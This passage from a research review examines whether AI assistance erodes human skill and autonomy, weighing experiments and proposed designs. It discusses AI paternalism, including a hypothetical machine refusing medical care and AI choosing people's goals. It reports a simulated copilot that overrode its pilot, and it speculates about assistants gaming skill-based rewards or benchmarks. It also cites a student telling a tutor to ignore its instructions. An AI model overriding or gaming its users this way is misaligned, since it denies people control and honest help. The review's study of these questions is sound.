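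The capable person, however, can try dependence for a month and then go back to work, while the dependent person would need years to acquire the competence to make the same comparison. A preference seems to deserve more trust when someone can test it against the alternative, which gives a machine some reason to keep the capable life open. This supports caution but doesn't prove that dependence is bad, since many good decisions, such as having children, are also hard to test in advance.

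The problem is worse across generations. People who slide into dependence once objected to it, but their grandchildren may never have wanted anything else. Russell notes that newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults and probably acquire many of them from the behaviour of those around them. If so, the grandchildren's considered preferences might include no wish for competence, and a machine that served those preferences perfectly would have no reason to protect it. The machine could protect their competence only by giving weight to what the grandparents wanted for their descendants, and the grandchildren might reasonably ask why their grandparents should decide.

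Rousse offers a better reply to the second half of the dilemma than an appeal to the grandparents. On Rousse's view, enfeeblement damages the skills people use to discover what matters to them, put it into words, commit to it and act on it together. If that is right, something has gone wrong even when enfeebled people are content, because they are less able to find out whether they should be. The machine also has much less evidence of anyone's considered preferences if nobody reflects. The reply depends on people losing these skills along with their practical ones, which is far from certain, since someone who can't repair a power station may still think carefully about how to live.

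### Whether refusing help leaves people self-governing

An AI could prevent much of this by refusing to help people too much, regardless of what they said. That would be paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. A ministry's engineers might stay competent this way, but if the AI decides which tasks the ministry must do itself, the ministry is no longer in charge.

*When Autonomy Breaks* compares a future under benevolent AI to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interests. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one, during which she released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas, so she still had her skills but not the right to run her own life. A judge could end the arrangement in 2021 because the court was outside it. If AI held a conservatorship over everyone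 and also ran the courts, people would have nobody else to ask to end it.

Mitelut and his co-authors want AI to preserve human agency, but they also think that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether an action preserves it, because people are poor at noticing when they lose it. They consider it feasible that AI systems that chose people's goals for them would be safer than systems that pursued the goals people chose. That may be true, but people with no say in their own goals would not be governing themselves, even if they had many choices about how to pursue those goals.

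A refusal need not amount to this. When Alice asks the assistant to refuse her, the rule is hers. Odysseus made a similar rule when he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be untied. In the same way, a country governs itself if it votes for assistants to leave some of the work to people, but not if machines impose the same rule, even if its citizens learn just as much. The difference depends on who made the rule, whether people know about it, and whether they can repeal it by a procedure they control.

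The hard part is deciding when people can repeal the rule. A rule that people can cancel whenever they are tired will do little to keep them capable, but if they can never cancel it, the first generation has taken the decision away from all the others. Constitutions usually deal with this by making important changes slow, for example by requiring two votes several years apart. A rule about AI could work the same way. An engineer working late couldn't cancel it on the spot, but a public that still disliked it after five years could repeal it. Some people would then use the procedure to choose dependence, and an AI that respected their self-government would have to let them.

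*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes an ideal of a good assistant that leads to much the same conclusion. The assistant may put a person's values ahead of their immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It helps people make informed choices but doesn't pretend to know the best answer when the options are hard to compare. It could warn the junior engineer about what they were losing, but if the engineer understood and still preferred to go home early for the next thirty years, it would have no further objection.

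How much a refusal restricts people also depends on what else they can do. A student can still write an essay that an assistant refuses to write, but a machine that runs the only hospital and won't treat a broken leg, so that people will learn to set bones, is effectively using force. As people lose skills, more refusals leave them without an alternative. Machines that withhold help to preserve people's skills would therefore do better to start early, while people can still manage without it.

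### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that enfeeblement would threaten people even with fully aligned AI is weakest when a single system serves everyone's considered preferences, and those preferences are stable and include staying capable. The system could pay for enough people to learn skills, enforce fair competition between firms and refuse help under rules that people had chosen. Anyone who still expected enfeeblement would have to argue that the system was not doing what people wanted. The remaining objection would be to the system's power, because people who could not dismiss it would depend on it continuing to serve them.

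If each person has a separate AI loyal only to them, enfeeblement could still threaten people, but only if they benefit substantially from widespread competence, too few of them learn for pleasure or out of generosity, and no institution can make everyone share the work of learning. Aligning each assistant better with its owner would not remove the danger, because these conditions concern people and institutions and could all hold even if every assistant were perfectly aligned.

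The question is hardest to answer when people's preferences change, because it is then unclear what full alignment means. If a person's earlier and later selves disagree, someone has to decide which one counts before a machine can be fully aligned with that person, and calling a machine "fully aligned" makes that decision by definition. A machine aligned with the later self may enfeeble people and earn their approval, while one aligned with the earlier self may keep people capable against their will.

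The remaining case is people who understand what they would lose, can still reverse the decision, and choose dependence anyway. 80,000 Hours allows that humanity might one day be happy to hand the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants, and distinguishes this from losing control by accident in a way few people would endorse. Opponents of the deliberate choice can argue, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, that it is bad for people even if they want it, but they can't call it a failure of alignment. People born later would also need to be able to reverse the choice, which is difficult if nobody alive remembers how to do the work.

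## What studies show about AI use and human skill

The argument for enfeeblement rests on three testable claims: that using AI weakens what people can do without it, that people stop learning once machines do the work, and that people with less skill are worse at supervising or replacing AI. Experiments support the first claim fairly well for people who are learning something new, but much less for experts. Evidence that people stop learning, or that lost skill makes them worse at supervising AI, comes mostly from surveys.

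### Working alone after using AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some people had a chatbot that had been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get one. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

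The table gives the results for the final three problems. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
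| Fractions, with a screening test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, presumably because people who couldn't do fractions could still copy the chatbot's answers. The second experiment screened people before anyone had access to AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Both gaps were clear again in the reading experiment.

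How people used the chatbot seems to matter, though the differences in results may partly reflect who chose to use it in each way. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The few who ignored the chatbot solved 89%, well above the control group. Since neither of these last two groups got help from a chatbot, those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups did about equally well on the screening test, but its three short problems are only a rough measure of ability or determination.

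The control group also got more practice, so part of the result is that people learn little from problems they don't solve, which is a failure to gain skill rather than a loss of it. But people who asked for answers also did 11 points worse than on their own screening test, while the control group held steady, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder. If so, the effect might wear off by the next morning, but this is unknown because participants were tested straight after 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

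In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people more like the engineers on the pension team. They asked 52 programmers, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

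The gap was widest on debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Within the AI group, those who had the chatbot write the code or repeatedly repair it averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had between two and seven members, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern resembles the one among Liu's hint-seekers. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against the employer's commercial interest.

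Two larger trials suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on whether people do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which ranks the evidence by how well it supports causal claims, puts both in its top tier. In one, about a thousand high-school students did 48% better on maths practice with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, but then 17% worse on an exam without it, than students who had never had it. In the other, 968 people practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. The paper notes that neither trial measured what participants were thinking about, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

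### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

To show that AI erodes a skill, researchers need to study experts who already have it, not students who copied answers and never learned it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the doctors' four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The clinics used the AI only on some days.

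Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The drop in adenoma detection may have a cause other than lost skill. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the period after AI was introduced, with or without its help, compared with 795 in the period before. The doctors may have been rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate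 than before the clinics had it. That would fit a change in patients, but it would also fit a loss of skill that the AI made up for by about half, which is closer to how Budzyń and colleagues see it.

The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, which supports their interpretation. The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, so that change alone would be expected to raise the rate. But the rate fell most at the clinics where it had started highest, which weakens their interpretation because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

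In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted their skill to other parts of the procedure. With a machine watching for growths, a doctor might focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This would be harmless until the machine failed or misled the doctor. The study mainly measured how often doctors found growths, so it can't show whether they got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

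Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, later helped test the hypothesis in Norway, where the results did not support it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors improved while using AI, but once they stopped, they did no better or worse than before they had it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

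The Norwegian trial is good evidence against a large loss of skill, though it could easily have missed a small one. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but it has a wide interval of its own, and the two studies counted different growths. Also, three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

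Other research on colonoscopy is, if anything, reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a similar conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So it is not yet clear that experts lose an established skill after months of using AI. A surgeon or engineer who stopped practising for ten years because AI did the work would be a different case, which can't be studied yet because AI that capable has not existed for ten years.

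### Whether people stop learning

Mathematicians are among the first people to see a machine do the central part of their work. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians in September and early October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents replied before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

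Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They shared it through department mailing lists, conference chats and friends, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, the 69.9% combines people who expect to find no job with people who no longer want one, and only the second group has lost the wish to learn.

Some of the written comments are about jobs. One respondent fears that administrators will prefer $2,000 of AI to a postdoc costing $40,000 a year. Another plans to continue with mathematics for now and change careers when forced to. Both would presumably stay if someone paid them to. Other comments describe something closer to what Russell predicts. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, saw an AI immediately find a much shorter one, and gave up doing such proofs alone.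 Another, who lets AI explain difficult papers, writes "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider" and finds that each struggle avoided makes the next one harder.

Some respondents want to learn as much as ever. One never cared much about making discoveries personally and writes that "however I get to know is fine." Another expects that some people will always want to understand, as they did after calculators were introduced. The published comments are a random half of those the survey had permission to quote, so they show that all these attitudes exist but not how common each one is.

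Several comments suggest that competition can discourage learning even in people who value it. One doctoral student avoids AI to become a better mathematician, and sees other students who use it publish more papers. Another would gladly follow a field-wide rule limiting AI, but feels pressure to use it while there isn't one. This closely resembles Meng's model, where each engineer would like everyone to stay in practice but still does better by giving up practice. These comments are some of the best evidence that the model describes real people, though they are few and anonymous.

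The difference between lost prospects and a lost wish to learn matters for policy. If young mathematicians are leaving only because they expect no jobs, a government could keep them by funding jobs. If solving problems has come to seem pointless to them, a salary would keep them employed but might not keep them solving problems. The survey also left out people who never started mathematics. Its respondents had already spent years on it, whereas Russell worries most about nineteen-year-olds who have yet to choose a field.

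Programmers may learn less on the job when they use AI. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they program with AI, they read less documentation, learn fewer new programming languages and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported solving hard problems on their own about as often as before. Learning fewer languages may be sensible when the AI can write in all of them, so this looks more like a change in what developers learn than a refusal to learn.

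*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) raises a more serious concern about beginners. Students used to learn how software works by writing code, and they write less of it now that AI can write it for them. A university could therefore enroll as many computer science students as ever but graduate fewer who understand how a program works.

Figures on enrolment and hiring would be better evidence about training than any opinion survey, but they too combine motive with opportunity. If fewer people apply to study computer science, they may have lost interest or may just be responding to news about jobs. When firms hire fewer junior engineers, as Narayanan and Kapoor report, fewer people can learn the trade at work, however keen they are. Researchers could separate motive from opportunity more cleanly by guaranteeing some students a job after their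 course and checking whether applications recovered. They could also follow people with no career reason to learn, such as retired people taking free programming courses.

### Checking what AI produces

Experienced programmers check AI's work most carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of programmers, found that only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The share was about half among those with eight or more years' experience and never above 13% among those with less. Careful readers also reported fewer times when they had accepted code that later turned out to have a bug, although 99.1% of respondents had done so at least once.

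The survey can't establish that people learn to check code by writing it for years, or that newcomers who never write it will never learn to check it, though this pessimistic reading may be right. Experienced programmers tend to have more responsible jobs, in which mistakes have worse consequences. Careless programmers may also leave the profession before their eighth year. And somebody with seven years' experience in 2026 started in 2019, well before AI could write much code, so if AI had caused the jump at eight years, it would have appeared at fewer years of experience.

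An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they wrote most of the program themselves. When the students then answered questions about their own code from memory, those who had used the agent did much worse (*d* > 0.80), even though it had shown them every change and summarised what it had done.

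The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better overall because they started from better programs, but when the first programs were equally good, they did worse than students who had not used it. Most students still preferred the agent.

Weak and strong programmers produced equally accurate websites with the agent, but the weak ones understood their sites less well. An employer who looked only at finished work would not know which engineers could supervise the agents. On the ministry's pension team, an engineer who understood the system and one who did not might have identical records until the agents failed.

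Still, these students had not lost any skill. They understood the code badly because they hadn't written it, and an expert reviewing a stranger's work would have the same problem. They also weren't asked to spot an agent's mistakes, which a supervisor has to do.

People who have the skill to check AI output can still check it poorly. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected help from AI, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI. Both effects are about attention and could appear on someone's first day with the tool. Marai and colleagues, who build AI systems for a living, admit that their own group adopted an AI model for outlining cells without looking into how it had been validated, because it did what they needed. If even they don't check, teaching everybody else to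 understand AI will not be enough to make them check.

Aviation has more experience with long-term automation than medicine does. In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016), which tested how well airline pilots flew approaches by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. This is fairly direct evidence that experts lose a skill they seldom use. The skill tested is the one pilots need to take over from an autopilot, which is different from the skill of supervising it. A pilot whose landings have become rough may still notice at once that the aircraft is heading for the wrong runway.

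Pilots are also a favourable case because airlines test them regularly in simulators, and an autopilot does a limited job that its designers understand in detail. An engineer reviewing hundreds of AI-written changes a day has neither advantage. None of these studies followed the same reviewers for several years to count how many planted errors they caught each year, which would provide the most useful evidence.

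### From one person's skill to a society's

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but they are better evidence for Russell's argument. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people whom institutions no longer need, and those people could still be skilled at tasks such as fractions. Even for Russell's argument, the experiments fall far short of establishing the conclusion. They measure individuals for a few minutes or months, usually on one task, while Russell describes whole societies over generations. None of them showed a society permanently losing a capacity, and it is hard to see how an experiment could.

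Average skill also matters less to a society than whether enough skilled people remain and newcomers replace them. A more telling study would therefore test organisations repeatedly as staff came and went. Suppose 60 public offices, each running its own payment system, took part for six years. Researchers would randomly assign 20 to hand maintenance to AI agents, 20 to use agents but run the system by hand for one week every three months, and 20 to go without agents until the study ended. Once a year, they would plant faults in a copy of each system and count how many the staff found. They would also switch off the agents in a rehearsal and time how long each office took to pay everyone. They would give recruits and veterans the same tests separately, since an office may do well only because its older engineers learned the work before AI.

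In the sixth year, the researchers would try to restore any lost skill, which no experiment described here attempted. Half the offices could learn only from AI teachers and half from human engineers, to test whether machines can teach people the knowledge they have given up. Suppose the offices relying on agents took two days to restore payments at the start and twenty by the fifth year. If a month of training brought them back to two, the loss would be real but easy to reverse, and the argument's last premise would look weak. If veterans recovered and recruits did not, Russell's account of knowledge lapsing between generations would look much stronger.

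Such a study would be expensive and difficult to run. Offices without agents would have higher costs than the others and might drop out. Their staff might also use AI secretly. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after firmer instructions. Researchers would have to begin soon, while there are still enough engineers who learned the work without AI. Even then, the offices could borrow engineers from one another, so the study would not test a loss of skill across a whole society.

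## Designing AI systems that keep their users capable

Researchers have built and tested milder versions of Russell's hypothetical machine that declines to tie people's shoelaces. Some give hints instead of answers, and others make users reach a judgement before seeing the machine's. Researchers have also proposed rewarding an assistant for what its users can later do alone, or for keeping many options open to them. In most of the experiments, participants had agreed to use the assistant they were given, but people outside the laboratory can switch to a different one.

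### Hints instead of answers

The trial in which high-school students did worse in mathematics exams after practising with a plain GPT-4 chatbot also tested a version that gave hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which was run in Turkey in autumn 2023 and randomly assigned classes to practise with the plain chatbot, the version that gave hints, or only their books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without books or laptops.

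The plain chatbot usually gave an answer when asked. The tutoring version had instructions never to reveal the full solution, to ask students what they had tried, and to start with the smallest useful hint. It also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The chatbot rows in the table show the average score of students without AI plus each version's estimated effect.

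| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The tutoring version removed almost all of the harm. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice as those who had only books, but they did no better in the exam, although they believed they had.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the plain chatbot did harm. Students seem to have copied its answers, as their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, but there was no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam questions resembling the problems it tended to reason through wrongly, as they should have if its errors had misled them. Withholding answers was therefore probably a more important safeguard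 than giving the chatbot correct answers to work from, but the trial can't establish this because the tutoring version did both.

Edutopia describes a trial in which a chatbot with similar rules taught 186 Harvard physics undergraduates more in less time than an ordinary class did. The chatbot revealed one step at a time and could confirm a right answer but not supply one. The result is good evidence that such a tutor can teach. The Turkish students had already had the lesson, so their trial instead tested whether a chatbot spoils the practice that follows.

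Students may not always need a specially designed AI tutor. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Access to AI was assigned at random, but students apparently chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may have been more motivated to begin with.

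Withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and some students find ways round it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, therefore left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In their trial, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance unless they explicitly asked for the solution. After each problem, some participants also read a short account of how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice.

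Participants who got this feedback solved about 65% of the problems on a later test without AI, while those who had the assistant but no feedback solved about 60%. People who had practised without AI also solved 65%, so the feedback seems to have prevented a small loss rather than produced a gain. Even this benefit is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero. The feedback also seemed to interrupt the habit of requesting complete answers. After requesting one, participants requested the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

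### Judgement before advice

A hint is of little use to a doctor who already knows how to read a scan. The danger for such people is that they stop using their judgement. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose.

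Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

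When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. But across all questions, people chose correctly 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. An employer who looked only at average results would see no reason to slow staff down. The benefit would be even harder to see with an AI that made one mistake in a thousand.

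People also gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

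Buçinca and her colleagues measured decisions people made with an AI present, not what they could do months later. Answering first plausibly preserves skill, since a doctor who reads every scan before seeing the AI's marks is still practising. A 30-second wait is less promising, because the doctor can spend it without examining the scan.

The time required is a problem in fast-moving work. Suppose the engineers on the pension team had to record their own verdict on each change before seeing the AI agent's. At five minutes each, the day's four hundred changes would take 33 hours. Reviewing ten randomly chosen changes a day this way would take 50 minutes, which might be enough to keep one engineer in practice but not to check the system.

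### Rewarding what people can do alone

Hints and forcing are rules that designers add to an assistant. A more ambitious approach changes what its training rewards. Liu and colleagues call teaching by questions a "band-aid" and want developers to improve what people can do without AI as well as what they can do with it. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest adding the user's critical thinking to the qualities that training rewards.

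A simple version of such a reward would be

R = H + λU

where H is how much the assistant helps now, U is how much the user improves on a later test without AI, and λ is the weight on that improvement. Suppose that giving the junior engineer the corrected code scores 10 for immediate help and 0 for improvement, while a hint scores 7 and 2. The hint wins only if λ is more than 1.5. An engineer with a midnight deadline would want λ close to zero, and the ministry might want it higher. The company selling the assistant would probably choose whatever value kept its customers.

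U is difficult to measure because developers would have to test people without AI weeks or months later and compare them with similar people who had a different assistant. In the British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers got quick results from the mathematics website the students were already using, but these gave only a partial view of long-term learning. To measure long-term learning, the report recommends giving each student one kind of support throughout a study, following them for several months and using outside exams. A developer training an assistant would need such results for many users.

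A quick substitute would be easier to collect but also easier to game. If the later test always contained the same kind of fault, the assistant could earn a high reward by drilling engineers on that fault, without making them any better at running the system.

Buçinca and colleagues tried this approach on a small scale in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024). They used records of earlier sessions to train systems that chose what kind of help to show. Systems trained to improve people's decisions did so, but those trained to improve people's learning succeeded only some of the time.

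### Keeping options open

Assistance through empowerment needs no later test, and the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. It just tries to put the person in a position to bring about many different results. In words, a person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that their actions could carry about what happens next. In symbols,

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present situation, A is the person's actions and S′ is the situation that follows. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and the maximum covers every way of choosing the actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can reach. Eight possible results give 3 bits. As *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out, the figure is zero when every action leads to the same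 place.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors and doesn't know where a person wants to go. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot can therefore give the person access to every destination they could reach by opening only two doors.

One simulation involved a person trapped by heavy blocks. A robot that tried to guess the person's goal succeeded only about half the time when the real goal was missing from its list of possible goals, partly because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. A robot that maximised empowerment always succeeded, though it took more steps. In a study with 20 people steering a simulated spacecraft, the landing rate rose from 17% to 33% when the AI copilot's reward included empowerment. But when empowerment counted for too much, the copilot overrode the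 pilot and hovered, which kept the pilot from landing. It presumably did this because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Its assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation, and the method keeps the longest one above a threshold. With a threshold of one in eight, a run of words that are each 90% predictable can continue for 19 words, but a word with a 10% probability stops it at once.

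One study of 18 programmers tested an assistant that writes predictable code and leaves decisions to people. Participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. This is encouraging, but beginners learn partly by writing predictable code. An assistant that writes all of it may leave the important choices to people who never got the practice needed to make them well.

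Having many options is not the same as having skill. A piano has 88 keys, so anyone sitting at it can produce 88¹⁰ different sequences of ten notes, or nearly 65 bits. The formula therefore gives a beginner and a concert pianist the same score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the maximum in the formula scores a situation and does not model what the person will do.

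*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much a person's actions affect the future while the person is interacting with the robot, so its measure can also miss the person's dependence on the machine. Suppose an engineer can put the pension system into 4 different states by hand, or into 64 by instructing an AI agent. After five years of instructing the agent, the engineer can do nothing by hand except leave the system as it is. The measure would not show this loss if the engineer could still reach all 64 states through the agent.

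| | States reachable with the agent | Empowerment with the agent | States reachable alone | Empowerment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 64 | 6 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Fifth year | 64 | 6 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

If an agent is rewarded for the engineer's empowerment measured while the agent is running, its reward would not fall as the engineer's skill disappeared. Designers could reward the last column instead, but that would require testing what each engineer could do by hand, and empowerment was supposed to avoid such tests.

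### What developers do now

The large AI companies have adopted the simplest of these ideas. ChatGPT has a study mode, Gemini has guided learning and Claude has a learning mode, all of which emphasise guiding questions over finished answers. These modes are optional, and the same products will also do the student's work. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, students could switch it off at any time.

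Companies have also written policies on dependence. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. This is close to serving considered preferences, but a junior engineer who never mentions wanting to learn will usually just get the code.

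OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, leaves more of the decision to whoever builds a product with the model. In one of its examples, a company sets up a mathematics tutor that gives hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. Under the spec, the model should keep giving hints. A section added in late 2025 discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a separate concern from losing skills.

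HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests that Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, checks some of this behaviour. Language models write messages from imaginary users and grade the replies on six qualities, including whether the assistant encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Companies have since replaced most of those models. An assistant might also score well by offering explanations that nobody reads, because the tests grade its replies and don't measure their effect on people.

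Changing how an assistant responds is technically easy. Chalkidis and Søgaard added one paragraph of instructions to a DeepSeek model, and it responded to a recipe request with questions for the user to think about instead of a long, finished answer. They see no clear commercial reason for a company to do this, since it makes the product more demanding and may lead people to use it less.

### Whether people would use them

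The central objection to all these designs is that users and firms will prefer an assistant that does the work for them. Evidence from study habits supports this. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million learning sessions on ALEKS, a teaching program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% in colleges, 31.3% in high schools and 9.0% in middle schools, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. ALEKS taught as well as before, but students could now get answers elsewhere, and Cosyn and Kurd-Misto found signs that they were learning less.

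The programmers who liked Ellis's more restrained assistant are a partial counterexample, but they may have liked it because it interrupted them less and made fewer wrong guesses rather than because it left them something to learn. Figures on how many students leave a study mode switched on would be better evidence, but AI companies have published little about this.

Defaults seem to make a difference. In the trial by Maier and colleagues, people had to request a complete answer explicitly, and fewer than 40% of those who had only the assistant ever did. In Liu's second experiment, where the assistant did not start with guidance, most people used it mainly to get answers. The comparison is suggestive because both studies used fraction problems and paid online volunteers, but other differences between them may matter too. People with a deadline would also be more likely to ask for the complete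 answer. A default also avoids most of the paternalism of a refusal, since anyone who wants the answer can still get it.

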